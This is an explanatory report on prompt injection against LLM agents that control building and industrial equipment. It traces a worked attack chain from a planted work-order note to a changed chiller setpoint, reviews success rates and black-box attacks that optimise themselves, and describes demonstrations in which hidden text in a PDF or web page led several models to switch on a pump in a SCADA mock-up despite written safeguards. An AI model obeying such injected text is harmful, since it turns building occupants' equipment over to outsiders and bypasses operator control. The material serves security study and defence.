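# Prompt injection against language models that run buildings and control systems: attack success rates, black-box conditions and defences

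## How injected text reaches a language model that controls equipment

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a model that reads and writes text and, when given tools, can issue commands to other software. The attacker places text in the model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instruction instead of the operator's. In an office assistant, a successful attack might leak a document or falsify a summary. Engineers have begun to connect LLMs to building and industrial control systems, where the same attack could change a temperature or stop a pump. No published controlled study appears to have measured prompt injection against an LLM that runs a commercial building. The available numbers come from studies of robots, home assistants, industrial documents and simulated control rooms. How well these results apply to commercial buildings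 depends on how a building's equipment, software and text are connected.

### Equipment, controllers and points

A building management system (BMS) consists of the software and controllers that run a building's heating, cooling, ventilation, lighting and related equipment. The US standards institute NIST calls it a building automation system in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) and classes it as OT, meaning hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment.

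Sensors and actuators are at the bottom of a control system. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures and flows, and actuators move valves, dampers and fans. A local controller compares each measurement with a setpoint, or target value, and adjusts the actuator to reduce the difference. In NIST's example, a controller receives a room's temperature and humidity and, when these stray from the setpoints, signals a box in the air duct to change the airflow. This loop runs without an operator and handles only numbers.

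Supervisory software sits above the local controllers. It collects and stores readings, shows alarms to operators and sends new setpoints to the controllers. Industrial plants have much the same arrangement, and their supervisory software is often called SCADA. This similarity is the main reason tests on a simulated plant are relevant to building owners.

Each named value in such a system is called a point. Many buildings exchange points over BACnet, a protocol designed for building automation. According to the OPC Foundation's *General information to BACnet and OPC UA*, BACnet models each item as an object whose properties include text, such as a name and a description, as well as the present value, units and alarm limits. A water temperature of 7.1 in a BMS therefore comes with text that somebody typed, often years earlier. Objects that accept commands also have a priority array, with slots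 numbered 1 to 16 according to Tatsoft, a supplier of supervisory software. The object uses the value in the highest-ranking occupied slot, so a manual override can take precedence over a value that software has written.

In a hypothetical office building, a chiller's local controller keeps the chilled water at a setpoint of 7 °C, and pumps carry the water to cooling coils on each floor. Every morning an LLM agent reads the plant's points and the open work orders. The agent also has a tool that can write a new chilled-water setpoint.

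### Adviser, supervisor or agent

LLMs usually connect at the supervisory layer or above, because they are too slow for the control loops below. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies of LLMs in heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), found that LLMs take seconds to minutes to respond, while some control loops need a decision in under a second.

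A language model used as an adviser answers questions, and a person decides what to do. *LLM-based Question-Answer Framework for Sensor-driven HVAC System Interaction* (2025) describes one, JARVIS, which queries sensor data and replies in ordinary language. Text injected into an adviser can affect equipment only by misleading that person, who may well shut down a working chiller if they believe it has failed.

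Here, a supervisor proposes setpoints, and a person or a conventional control program approves them. Neubauer and colleagues consider one version of this the most credible near-term path for HVAC control: a physics-based model must approve each recommendation. An attacker must then produce a setpoint that also passes approval.

An agent reads data, chooses tools and acts on the results in a loop. Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, gave LLMs three tools that read, write or adjust values in an industrial controller. On a demonstrator with four parameters, five models carried out 90 to 98 percent of 50 spoken-style commands correctly, and the team then moved the design to a real spray-coating machine. The tests measured how well the models followed commands and included no attacks, but they show that it takes little more than a sentence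 to change a machine value once a model has the write tool.

Comparable tools exist for buildings. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for giving an LLM access to outside tools and data. The *BACnet MCP Server* package on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, has one tool for reading any BACnet property and another for writing it. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, lists a community-built server for a commercial building controller with a tool for writing setpoints. These listings don't show how many buildings run such software. In published studies, it is still rare for an LLM to issue commands without prior human approval. Neubauer and colleagues counted four studies out of 66 in which it did, all in low-stakes settings and none involving safety-critical equipment.

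A model's role depends more on its tools and permissions than on the model itself. Without its write tool, the chiller agent becomes an adviser that is just as vulnerable to prompt injection but has far less power to act on the injected instructions.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the model's own input, such as the chat window of an operator's assistant. Indirect prompt injection places the instruction in data that the model reads while doing a legitimate task. *Artificial intelligence prompt injection*, a guidance page from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, lists web pages, documents, emails and tickets as carriers.

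*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the usual setup for indirect prompt injection, in which an agent consults an outside source while working on a user's legitimate task. The attacker controls part of that source and does not need any contact with the agent when it acts. For example, an agent can read a note on Thursday that someone planted in a ticket on Monday.

Whether an injection is direct or indirect can depend on how the agent uses the text. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a study of LLM-directed robots, counts a compromised task queue as direct injection because the altered text arrives as the task. It counts text that enters through the robot's observations as indirect. By that rule, a work order is a direct channel if the agent's job is to carry out work orders, and an indirect one if the agent only consults them for background, as the chiller agent does. If a designer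 later lets the chiller agent "close out simple tickets", the whole ticket system becomes a direct channel, and the designer may not notice.

Both forms exploit the way an LLM receives its input. Before each step, the surrounding software assembles one long text from the operator's standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools, the task and whatever the tools have returned so far. In the system that Hofmann and colleagues built, the result of each tool call joins the message history, and the whole history goes back to the model, which then answers or calls another tool. The model handles this text as a sequence of tokens, short fragments of words, and computes a probability for the next one given all the earlier ones:

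p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The operator's rules and the work-order note are both part of the model's input sequence, x₁ to xₙ. Training can make the model likely to favour the rules, but nothing in the calculation forces it to.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which send the visitor's text to the database separately so that it never runs as a command. An LLM has no separate channel for data. Developers can mark the data sections of a prompt, and model makers can train models to rank instructions above data, but David C regards these as ways to reduce the risk and doubts that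 anyone will ever remove the flaw entirely. The post calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into using privileges the outsider lacks.

Injected instructions are harder to recognise in maintenance text than in the post's example, a CV with a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. Genuine work orders, unlike CVs, are full of instructions, such as "leave pump 2 off until Thursday" or "do not restart before the inspection". An agent that ignored them all would be useless for the job, so the model has to judge who wrote each instruction and with what authority, often with only the text itself as evidence.

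### The channels that carry text

An attacker needs a field that accepts free text and whose contents end up in the model's input. The fields in and around a building management system (BMS) differ mostly in who can write to them.

Point names and descriptions are the injection route closest to the equipment. *Most commonly used BACnet properties*, a page from the controller maker Beckhoff, lists an object's name, description and alarm texts in the same table as its present value and priority array. A tool that can read any property, such as the BACnet server on PyPI, can therefore return the description as well as the temperature. Changing a description normally takes engineering access or a compromised device, but descriptions are still an attractive place to hide text because few people reread them after the building opens.

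Alarm messages carry text further, into supervisory software. The OPC Foundation's *BACnetEventReportingType* gives each object that reports events three message strings, for its latest departure from normal, latest fault and latest return to normal. The Foundation's mapping from BACnet to OPC UA, the industrial data standard it maintains, copies a notification's message text into the message field of the supervisory event. Elipse Software, which supplies supervisory software, documents the configured texts as strings that a client can read and write. Someone who alters a configured text can therefore have it sent with the next alarm to a system such as an LLM that summarises alarms for the night shift.

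Message brokers pass messages between programs. A publisher sends a message, the payload, to a named topic, and every subscriber to that topic receives it. Coreflux, which sells such a broker, describes a link that gives each BACnet point its own topic, receives alarms and writes setpoints in response to messages. A payload may be a single number or a structured record with text fields for source, status or comment. An attacker needs permission to publish, which a poorly configured broker may grant to any device on the network.

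Attackers can insert text into work orders more easily, because work orders collect text from many people, such as tenants, cleaners, contractors and the help desk. Neubauer and colleagues list prompt injection through manuals, work orders and operator text among the barriers to deployment, and report that few of the designs they reviewed check where such input came from.

Manuals and data sheets usually reach the model through retrieval, in which a search step picks passages from a document store and pastes them into the prompt. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) classes instructions hidden in retrieved material as a passive method. It contrasts this with active methods, where the attacker sends the text to the model, such as in an email that an assistant will summarise. A passive attacker must wait until the altered manual enters the store and someone asks a question close enough to the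 planted passage for the search to select it.

He and Jazizadeh (2025), in *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems*, built a prototype for homes that answers occupants' natural-language requests. If the occupant is the agent's user, a hostile request is direct injection. In an office tower, the occupant is more often a third party whose complaint reaches the plant agent as data. The same framework gathers calendar events and weather from outside services. On many systems, anyone who can send an invitation can write a calendar entry's title and description. A weather feed is mostly numbers, with some free text in its warnings, and an attacker would have to compromise the provider or the connection to change that text.

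Injected text can reach the model through tool descriptions, which are easy to overlook because they look like part of the program. An agent chooses a tool by reading its name, description and argument format, so these are in the model's input from the start. *SPA* (2026) points out that malicious metadata can steer the choice of tools before any tool has returned a result. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes a malicious MCP server whose tool descriptions contain hidden instructions to leak data. In a building, the attacker would have to get the operator to install such a server, or tamper with one already in use.

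Prompt injection is most useful to an attacker who can write text the model reads but cannot change setpoints directly, such as a tenant with a ticket account. An intruder who can already publish to the broker's setpoint topic gains little, because sending the command directly is simpler. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026), a study of robots, acknowledges the same about an intruder on a robot's internal network, who could drive the motors without going through the LLM. The argument for studying injection even in these cases is that it is harder to detect, because the command comes from the usual controller and the logs show a plausible reason for it.

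### Why a number cannot carry an instruction

A purely numeric sensor reading cannot carry an instruction. If the software accepts only a number for the chilled-water temperature, an attacker can set it to 7.1 or 70 but cannot add a command for the model. Injection through sensor data therefore needs either a text field beside the number or a step that turns readings into text.

Text recognition on camera images and speech recognition on microphone audio let an attacker choose the words, so whatever someone prints on a label or says aloud can reach the model. Other conversion steps have a fixed vocabulary. In one of Dorzhiev's experiments, software divides 360 distance readings into eight directions and describes each as clear or close. An attacker who forges the readings can choose among these descriptions but cannot add a sentence. Dorzhiev calls this "context poisoning" and includes it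 under a broad definition of prompt injection. Under the narrower definition above, it is false data injection against an LLM, so a success rate from that experiment is not evidence of whether a model obeys planted text.

A designer can deliberately restrict a model's input to a fixed vocabulary. *Think Fast* (2025), a system that uses an LLM to explain attacks on networked devices, converts measurements to normalised numbers and adds descriptions from a fixed library before it builds the prompt. The paper presents this as a way to reduce the attack surface for prompt injection. That reasoning applies only to this channel, and a building that used the method could still be exposed to text injected through its work orders.

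False data injection means feeding a controller a false measurement that contains no instruction. It predates LLMs and does not require one. In *Vulnerability of Building Energy Management against Targeted False Data Injection Attacks*, Ge, Norouzi and colleagues (2023) simulated a commercial building with five rooms and shifted one room's temperature reading by up to 5 degrees either way, computing the shifts to make the heat pump work as hard as possible. Both types of controller they tested worked as designed, but the false readings affected the equipment differently. With a controller that plans ahead using a model of the building, three months of attack cut the heat pump's estimated life from 15 years to 13.2. With a simpler feedback controller, the heat pump's estimated life did not change, but a valve in another room operated 980 times, up from 33.

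In the chiller plant, the two attacks leave different evidence. Let r be the setpoint, y the true water temperature and a the error that the attacker adds to the sensor reading. A controller that removes any lasting gap between reading and setpoint will settle where y + a = r, so y = r − a. With r = 7 °C and a = 2 °C, the true water temperature falls to 5 °C while every screen shows 7 °C. Prompt injection through the agent changes r. If the agent writes 12 °C, the water settles at 12 °C, the sensor correctly reads 12 °C, and the BMS log records the write. A second thermometer would expose the false sensor reading but not the injected setpoint. To detect the injected setpoint, someone has to check the log and ask why the value changed.

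An LLM can be exposed to false readings and injected text at the same time. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) studied a simulated controller that follows German electricity demand and an LLM that explains the controller's actions to operators. One attacker could alter only the demand figures, and another could alter only a text field that names each figure's source and might in practice come from SCADA tags. The first attacker added 600 MW to ten consecutive readings, and none of the 30 explanations from three LLMs flagged a problem. Raval and colleagues warn that they tested only one size of error and did not check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught it. Their LLM controlled no equipment, but the data layout is relevant to buildings because a BACnet point also pairs a number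 with text that may come from a different source.

### From a work-order note to a changed setpoint

Suppose the attacker is a tenant in the invented office building, with an ordinary help-desk account and no access to the BMS. A planted note can raise the chilled-water temperature only if all of the following happen.

1. The note gets in. The tenant reports a leak near the plant room and adds a remark, in the style of a contractor's request, that the chilled water has to stay at 12 °C during the repair. The notes field must accept free text, and nobody at the help desk may delete the remark.

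2. The agent retrieves the ticket. On its morning run it asks for open work orders that concern the cooling plant. The ticket must still be open and must carry a category or keyword that matches the search.

3. The note reaches the model with its meaning intact. If the software passes on only the ticket number, the equipment code and the status, the attack ends here. A summary written by another LLM may drop the remark, or may repeat it in cleaner prose.

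4. The model acts on the note. It has to treat the remark as a reason to change the setpoint and not as something to report to the operator. This is the step where chance enters, and the outcome varies with the model, the wording and the operator's standing instructions. The remark need not even be a command: a false statement that the repair requires warmer water can lead to the same result.

5. The model makes a valid tool call. It must have a tool that writes, pick the right point and supply a value in the right form. The tenant needs no knowledge of BACnet for this, because the agent already holds the addresses and point names and does the translation.

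6. Nothing rejects the command. A person may have to approve it, or there may be an action gate, a check outside the LLM that accepts or rejects each command before it reaches equipment. A permitted range of 6 to 9 °C would stop a write of 12 °C and let one of 9 °C through.

7. The BMS accepts the write. The agent's account needs permission to change that point, and no higher-ranking command may occupy the priority array. If an operator has fixed the setpoint by hand at a higher priority, the agent's value goes into its slot and has no effect.

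8. The new value lasts. The chiller's controller now holds 12 °C, and the cooling coils remove less heat and less moisture from the air. Before the rooms become uncomfortable, the setpoint has to survive any scheduled reset, the agent's own next run and the attention of whoever is watching the screens.

If all eight conditions hold, the BMS log shows a valid command from the agent's account at the usual hour, and the tenant's name appears only in the ticket.

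## What an attack success rate measures and what "black-box" means

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts in which the attacker reached a stated goal:

ASR = successes ÷ attempts

A study has to define both a success and an attempt for its ASR to be interpretable. In an invented example, a tester plants the tenant's note in the chiller agent's work orders on 100 simulated mornings. The agent's summary repeats the request for 12 °C water on 60 of them. The agent calls its write tool on 40, and the action gate lets 10 of those calls through. The water warms up on only 8 of those 10 mornings, because an operator had fixed the setpoint by hand on the other two. A paper could correctly report the ASR of this one attack as 60, 40, 10 or 8 percent.

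### What counts as a success

Published studies count an attack as successful at very different stages. *AttackEval* (2026) sends 250 attack texts at a set of defences and counts a success whenever a text gets past the defence to the model, so even an ASR of 100 percent would not show that any model obeyed. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) counts a success only if the agent runs the malicious function, such as sending an email when the user only wanted a summary. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) also requires that the agent pick the exact tool and that every number it passes to the tool match the attacker's target.

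AgentDojo, a test framework that many of these studies share, checks the result of the call. Its agents work with simulated email, bank accounts, travel bookings and team chat, and its code inspects these afterwards to see whether the message was sent or the money moved. Among general tests, this is the closest to measuring whether equipment changed state. But a simulated bank account has no local controller or manual override, so an AgentDojo success corresponds roughly to a setpoint write that the BMS accepted.

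A stricter criterion for attack success is not always more realistic. Under the rule that Kurakin and colleagues use, an agent that wrote 11 °C when the attacker wanted 12 °C would count as having resisted, even though tenants would hardly notice the difference.

An attack with several stages succeeds less often than its first stage alone, because later stages can fail. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested data theft in which the agent had to extract private information and then send it out. Against the model MiniMax-M2.7, the extraction worked in 75 percent of cases and the whole theft in 44.5 percent. A building attack would also have two stages if the agent had to look up a point before writing to it.

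It also matters whether the agent still does its ordinary job. *Learning to Inject* (2026) separates attacks that leave the user's task intact from attacks that succeed only by disrupting it, because users may never notice the first kind. If the chiller agent writes 12 °C but fails to send its morning report, somebody may well investigate. In one of the tests by Chen and colleagues, the attack reached its goal in 47.8 percent of cases, but the agent also finished the user's task in only 28.8 percent.

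Finally, someone or something has to judge each attempt, and in many studies the judge is another LLM. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how its mistakes feed into the result. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average

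measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. The measured rates are 60 percent and 46 percent because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the two systems. Tests on building systems could avoid this problem, since a BMS can log every write and a few lines of code can compare the log with the attacker's goal.

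### The no-attack baseline

An agent sometimes does what the attacker wants without any attack. A chiller agent might raise the setpoint on a mild morning to save energy, and a tester who had planted a note asking for a higher setpoint that day would count this as a successful attack. The no-attack baseline is how often the agent does what the attacker wants in runs without an attack.

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports such baselines for LLMs that process long documents. In one test, GPT-4.1 reviewed code changes and the attacker wanted them approved. It approved 27 percent with no injected text and 30 percent with a plain injected instruction. The instruction therefore added at most three percentage points, though someone who saw only the 30 percent would think the attack worked nearly a third of the time. Injected text posing as a message from a senior engineer raised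 the rate to 86 percent, an increase plainly due to the attack. For a newer model, GPT-5.6, the impersonation attack averaged 61 percent over four kinds of document, against a baseline of 8 percent.

The cleanest comparison runs each case twice, once with the injected text and once without. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) does this with scientific papers and compares the scores the model gives them. It includes only papers that the model first scored below 8, which leaves out those where the attacker had little to gain. The same method is easy on a simulated plant, because the tester can replay the same weather and readings. In a real building, conditions change from day to day, so a field test would need many days without an injection to establish the baseline.

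### How much a small test can show

With few trials, luck can move a measured rate far from the true one. The Wilson 95 percent interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a measured rate p̂ in n trials, with z = 1.96, its ends are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

When every trial succeeds, the lower end of the interval is n/(n + 3.84), so 30 successes in 30 trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 89 percent. When every trial fails, the upper end is 3.84/(n + 3.84), so 0 successes in 60 trials are compatible with a true rate as high as 6 percent. Liu and colleagues used 100 synthetic documents per task and put the widest interval at about 9.6 points either way, so the three-point gap between GPT-4.1's baseline and the plain attack is within the margin of error.

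The same arithmetic applies when no attack succeeds. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios of one test. If the scenarios are treated as independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.9 percent.

Trials are often less independent than their number suggests. Chen and colleagues ran 510 AgentDojo cases, made by combining each of 102 pairings of a user task and an attacker goal with five different starting texts. If a pairing that resists one text tends to resist the others, the results are less certain than those from 510 independent cases. For building owners, the larger doubt is whether simulated email and banking tasks resemble a plant room, which a confidence interval doesn't cover.

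### Repeated attempts

A planted note can get more than one chance. An agent that runs every quarter of an hour, instead of every morning, reads the open work orders 96 times a day. If the note has probability p of working in each cycle, and the cycles are independent, the chance of at least one success in K cycles is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 5 percent and K = 96, this comes to about 99 percent. The formula also shows that the small tests above are weak evidence of a low daily risk. A result of 0 in 60 is consistent with a rate as high as 6 percent per cycle, which would again make success within a day almost certain. To show that the daily risk is below 1 percent, a tester would have to show that the rate per cycle is below about 1 in 10,000, which by the Wilson formula takes roughly 37,000 trials without a single success.

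However, cycles are rarely independent. The agent reads the same note each time, with the same standing instructions and much the same plant data, so a note that failed at 9:00 will probably fail at 9:15. A measured rate of 5 percent could mean that every note has a 5 percent chance in every cycle, in which case nearly all of them work at least once within a day. It could also mean that 5 percent of notes always work and the rest never do, in which case the rate is still 5 percent after a day of repetition.

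Measured results fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on an older Anthropic model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38 percent after ten, close to the measured figure. After a hundred it would have been 99 percent, so some targets evidently resisted every attempt.

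The ASR also depends on the kind of task. For the later Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, the rate was 17.8 percent for one attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th. Neither rate was measured on a BMS.

Earlier attempts can also make later ones fail. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and trick it into revealing a secret file. More than 6,000 emails arrived and none succeeded. When the assistant read emails in batches, a few obvious early attacks made it more likely to treat the rest as attacks, and Irarrázaval had to change the setup so that it read each email afresh. A building agent that keeps notes between runs might also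 become more likely to reject later attacks. It might instead become more likely to accept them if Monday's log records the 12 °C setpoint as a normal adjustment for the repair.

Studies handle repeated tries differently, and this alone can reverse a comparison, so a baseline needs as many tries as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper on jailbreaking, in which users try to get forbidden answers out of a model. The paper reported a success rate of 89 percent for its own method and 31 percent for a rival, but its method had 392 tries at each request and the rival had one. If each try independently has a 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 392 tries succeeds 98 percent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated forbidden requests 50 times each on an older Llama 2 model, with no attack and a high randomness setting, and got at least one forbidden answer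 for 83 percent of the requests.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) avoids the confusion by reporting two rates, one for the first attempt and one for at least one success across all attempts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) takes the opposite approach by requiring an attack text to keep working when tested again, and finds that the ASR can fall sharply as the required number of evaluations rises from one to ten. This stricter rate may be the better guide for a setpoint that the agent resets every morning, because the attacker needs the note to work day after day.

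### What the attacker knows about the model

A black-box attack is one made without access to the model's weights or internal values. The term covers attackers who get very different amounts of feedback.

Researchers call an attack white-box, rather than black-box, when the attacker has the model's weights. The attacker can then calculate how each change to the text shifts the probability of the output they want. Some online services withhold the weights but return probabilities for the words in each reply. These still help the attacker, who can see when a new wording raises the chance of obedience, for example from 1 to 3 percent, even if the model refuses both times. Many services return only the reply, without these probabilities.

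An attacker targeting an agent may also see its tool calls or written reasoning. Kurakin and colleagues tested how much seeing the reasoning helps by using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to attack the stronger Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios, with up to 150 tries at each. The attacks succeeded in none of the scenarios when the target's reasoning was hidden and in 8 when it was visible.

In the most extreme case, the attacker gets no feedback at all. Irarrázaval's senders were nearly in this position, because the assistant had instructions not to answer emails. The tenant with a help-desk account gets little more feedback. The office may feel warmer by the afternoon, but a hot day or a blocked filter would have the same effect, so the tenant can't be sure the attack worked.

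### What the attacker knows about the plant

Knowing the model is different from knowing the building. A contractor who commissioned the BMS may know every point name and alarm limit but not which LLM reads them, while a stranger may have used the same LLM for months through a public service and know nothing about the chillers.

Black-box studies differ in how much of this second kind of knowledge the attacker has. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, assume that even a black-box attacker knows the agent's prompt templates and the format of its tools. Chen and colleagues give their attacker neither the system prompt nor the user's task.

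The tenant doesn't need most of this knowledge because, as Hofer and colleagues note, an agent's input usually already contains the tool formats and system details that an attack needs. Knowing the operating limits is more useful. An attacker who knows the action gate's range will ask for the highest value it accepts instead of risking a wasted attempt.

An attacker with either kind of knowledge still needs write access to a text channel that the agent reads. Most studies give the attacker this access from the start. Chen and colleagues let the attacker replace the contents of one source that the agent will retrieve, and Kurakin and colleagues put the attack text into the last tool result before the model's next step. Their rates therefore measure success only after the text has reached the model. If only one in four of the tenant's notes reached the model, an ASR of 40 percent would become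 10 percent per ticket.

### Attacks that improve by trial and error

Fixed attack texts are now a weak test. Kurakin and colleagues write that these texts had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025. In newer studies, a program revises the text after each failure, and the results show how much an attacker gains from feedback.

Zhang and colleagues worked with replies only. Their program appends a string of random tokens to the malicious instruction, changes part of the string, and asks the target model itself which of the two versions is more likely to trigger the unwanted action. It keeps the version that the model picks and repeats the process. Asking the model for a score from 1 to 100 had failed, at least in a related test with images, because the answers clustered at a few values such as 0, 5 and 95. Comparisons gave a usable signal. The team tested this on 56 cases adapted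 from AgentDojo, with models that newer ones have since replaced:

| Target model | ASR before optimisation | ASR using output probabilities | ASR using replies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42.1% | 61.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.6% | not available | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8% | not available | 62.5% |

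Hiding the output probabilities did little to protect these models. On GPT-4o, the two methods differed by one case out of 56.

Hofer and colleagues found that access to a model's weights helped attackers little. They compared two automated attacks on 80 AgentDojo pairings of a user task with an attacker goal. The white-box attack, GCG, uses the weights to choose replacement tokens for the attack text. In the black-box attack, TAP, one LLM writes candidate texts, another scores the target's responses, and the program develops the best candidates further. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, TAP had a success rate of about 45 percent and GCG about 24 percent. In part of the test, the team replaced GCG's calculated choices with random ones, and GCG did about as well as before.

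GPT-5 was much harder to attack. TAP succeeded in under 5 percent of trials, but its best variant succeeded at least once in four separate runs on 30 percent of the pairings. Blunt commands to abandon the current task mostly failed. Successful injections looked like ordinary document content, such as payment details in a bill, or presented the malicious action as a step required by the user's task. In a building, a remark that a repair needs warmer chilled water would have the same form.

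*IterInject* adds a diagnosis to the loop. After each try, a set of rules labels the outcome as success, partial success, detected or ignored, and an LLM rewrites the text using that label and the history of earlier tries. On the 510 AgentDojo cases, the ASR rose from 32.9 percent with fixed text to 47.8 percent with *IterInject* for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 11.6 to 17.5 percent for GLM-5.1, the most resistant of the four models. On InjecAgent, another benchmark for agents with tools, rates rose from under 4 percent to between 33 and 90 percent. These results come from single runs. The comparison is also uneven in the way that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise, because the fixed text had one try per case, while *IterInject* could work through ten disguises with up to seven or ten tries each.

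The most recent of these studies used the attack that requires the most effort. Kurakin and colleagues used 16 cooperating agents with a shared budget of 320 tries per scenario. With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, the attack succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 within 320. Against three leading open-weight models, it succeeded in 99 of 100. The attacker's goals were harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's task. The team had switched off the Gemini models' external defences, so the figures describe the models alone.

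### How many tries a building allows

The attacks in all four studies depend on repeated queries with some form of feedback. TAP and *IterInject* require access to the agent's responses or actions after each try, the swarm requires a score, and Zhang and colleagues' method requires a model that will answer comparison questions. A tenant has none of these. If the chiller agent reads tickets once a morning, 150 tries take five months, and someone at the help desk would surely ask why one ticket keeps changing. If the agent runs every 15 minutes, 150 tries would take less than two days, but the attacker would have to be able to edit the text and read the setpoint after each cycle. A contractor with read access to the BMS might be able to do both.

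Attacks can sometimes succeed with a small query budget. In a side test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, Kurakin and colleagues allowed 25 queries per scenario and left the external defences of Gemini 3.6 Flash on. The attack succeeded in 6 scenarios, or 7.5 percent (Wilson interval about 3 to 15 percent).

An attacker who knows which commercial model the building uses can also practise without touching the real plant, by renting the same model and connecting it to an imitation plant with one of the public BACnet tool packages. The attacker has to practise on the right model. Hofer and colleagues found that GCG texts that worked on Qwen3-4B had a success rate of roughly 22 to 36 percent on larger Qwen models but below 2 percent on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The imitation plant may have to be accurate as well. A reusable TAP text developed against GPT-5 on email, banking and chat tasks also worked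 on new tasks of those kinds, but it failed every time on travel bookings, which were not used to develop it.

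## Demonstrations on supervisory software and home assistants

Security researchers have publicly used prompt injection to trigger control commands on a mock-up of industrial supervisory software and in a real flat with an internet-connected boiler. They did not measure attack success rates, but their demonstrations show which steps between planting text and moving equipment an attacker can complete on working software.

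### Hidden text in a PDF starts a pump

In July 2025 the blogger veganmosfet tested an open-source MCP server for WinCC, Siemens's SCADA software, in *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*. The server lets an AI application read and write WinCC tags, which correspond to points in a BMS. The blogger connected the server to a simple mock-up of WinCC rather than a real plant.

In the test scenario, an engineer uses the Claude desktop application for both SCADA work and office chores. The engineer receives an email with a PDF attached and asks Claude to summarise it. The visible text is a request for a pay review. A line in small white type on a white background follows, partly encoded in base64, which turns readable text into a string of letters and digits. This hidden line contains an instruction to switch on a pump and a note that this is unimportant for the summary. Claude Sonnet 4 summarised the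 pay request normally but also called the write tool, which set the pump's tag to "true".

In the story, the pump then damages several machines, but the test only changed a value in the mock-up. The model, the desktop application and the MCP server were all real, so the demonstration shows that text in an office document can lead to a valid write command. It can't show whether that command would have started the pump in a real plant, because the agent's account might have lacked permission or an interlock (a rule in the equipment's own controls) might have kept the pump off.

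The test also assumed that the engineer, tired of confirmation requests, had clicked "always accept" for tag writes. That permission also covered the attacker's command. Without it, the engineer would have seen a request to start a pump during an email summary, and might well have refused.

The hidden line gave the pump's exact tag, which a contractor might know but a stranger probably would not. The document itself, however, had nothing to do with the plant. A facilities manager who connects one assistant to both a mailbox and a BMS gives anyone who can send an email a possible route to the chiller. According to veganmosfet, the attack did not depend on a bug in the MCP server.

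### The same attack on six models

In November 2025, veganmosfet repeated the idea in *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections* with a home-made agent and six models. The agent could fetch web pages, read files and use a new SCADA mock-up with four points: a pump's on/off command, its flow, a tank level and an alarm. The user asked the agent to fetch or summarise a web page that contained invisible text.

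The agent had two written safeguards: standing instructions to prefer safe, read-only commands unless the user explicitly asked for something else, and a warning in the write tool's description that the tool controlled real industrial equipment. Nothing outside the model checked permissions, and all six models switched the pump on.

The same hidden text worked on four of them: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-Coder-30B, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2. It contained a fake system error, which it said only starting the pump would fix, followed by a forged exchange in which the user agreed. GPT-4o needed a different text, which presented the command as a move in a harmless game. GPT-5 took the most work. Its text posed a riddle that the model had to solve to see the page and claimed that the equipment was not real. It also avoided ordinary words for writing a value, because GPT-5 refused plain write requests without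 explicit permission.

The post shows one success for each of the six models but does not give the number of attempts, so these successes do not amount to an ASR of 100 percent. If veganmosfet had tried one fixed text once on each model, six successes would be compatible with a true rate as low as 61 percent by the Wilson formula. But veganmosfet changed the text when a model resisted, and a tester who keeps revising until an attack works will end with a success however many attempts failed first. The post also says that reliable attack texts for GPT-5 would take more time, which suggests that the one it shows was not reliable. The comparison is better evidence that, among these since-replaced models, the larger commercial ones took more effort to fool.

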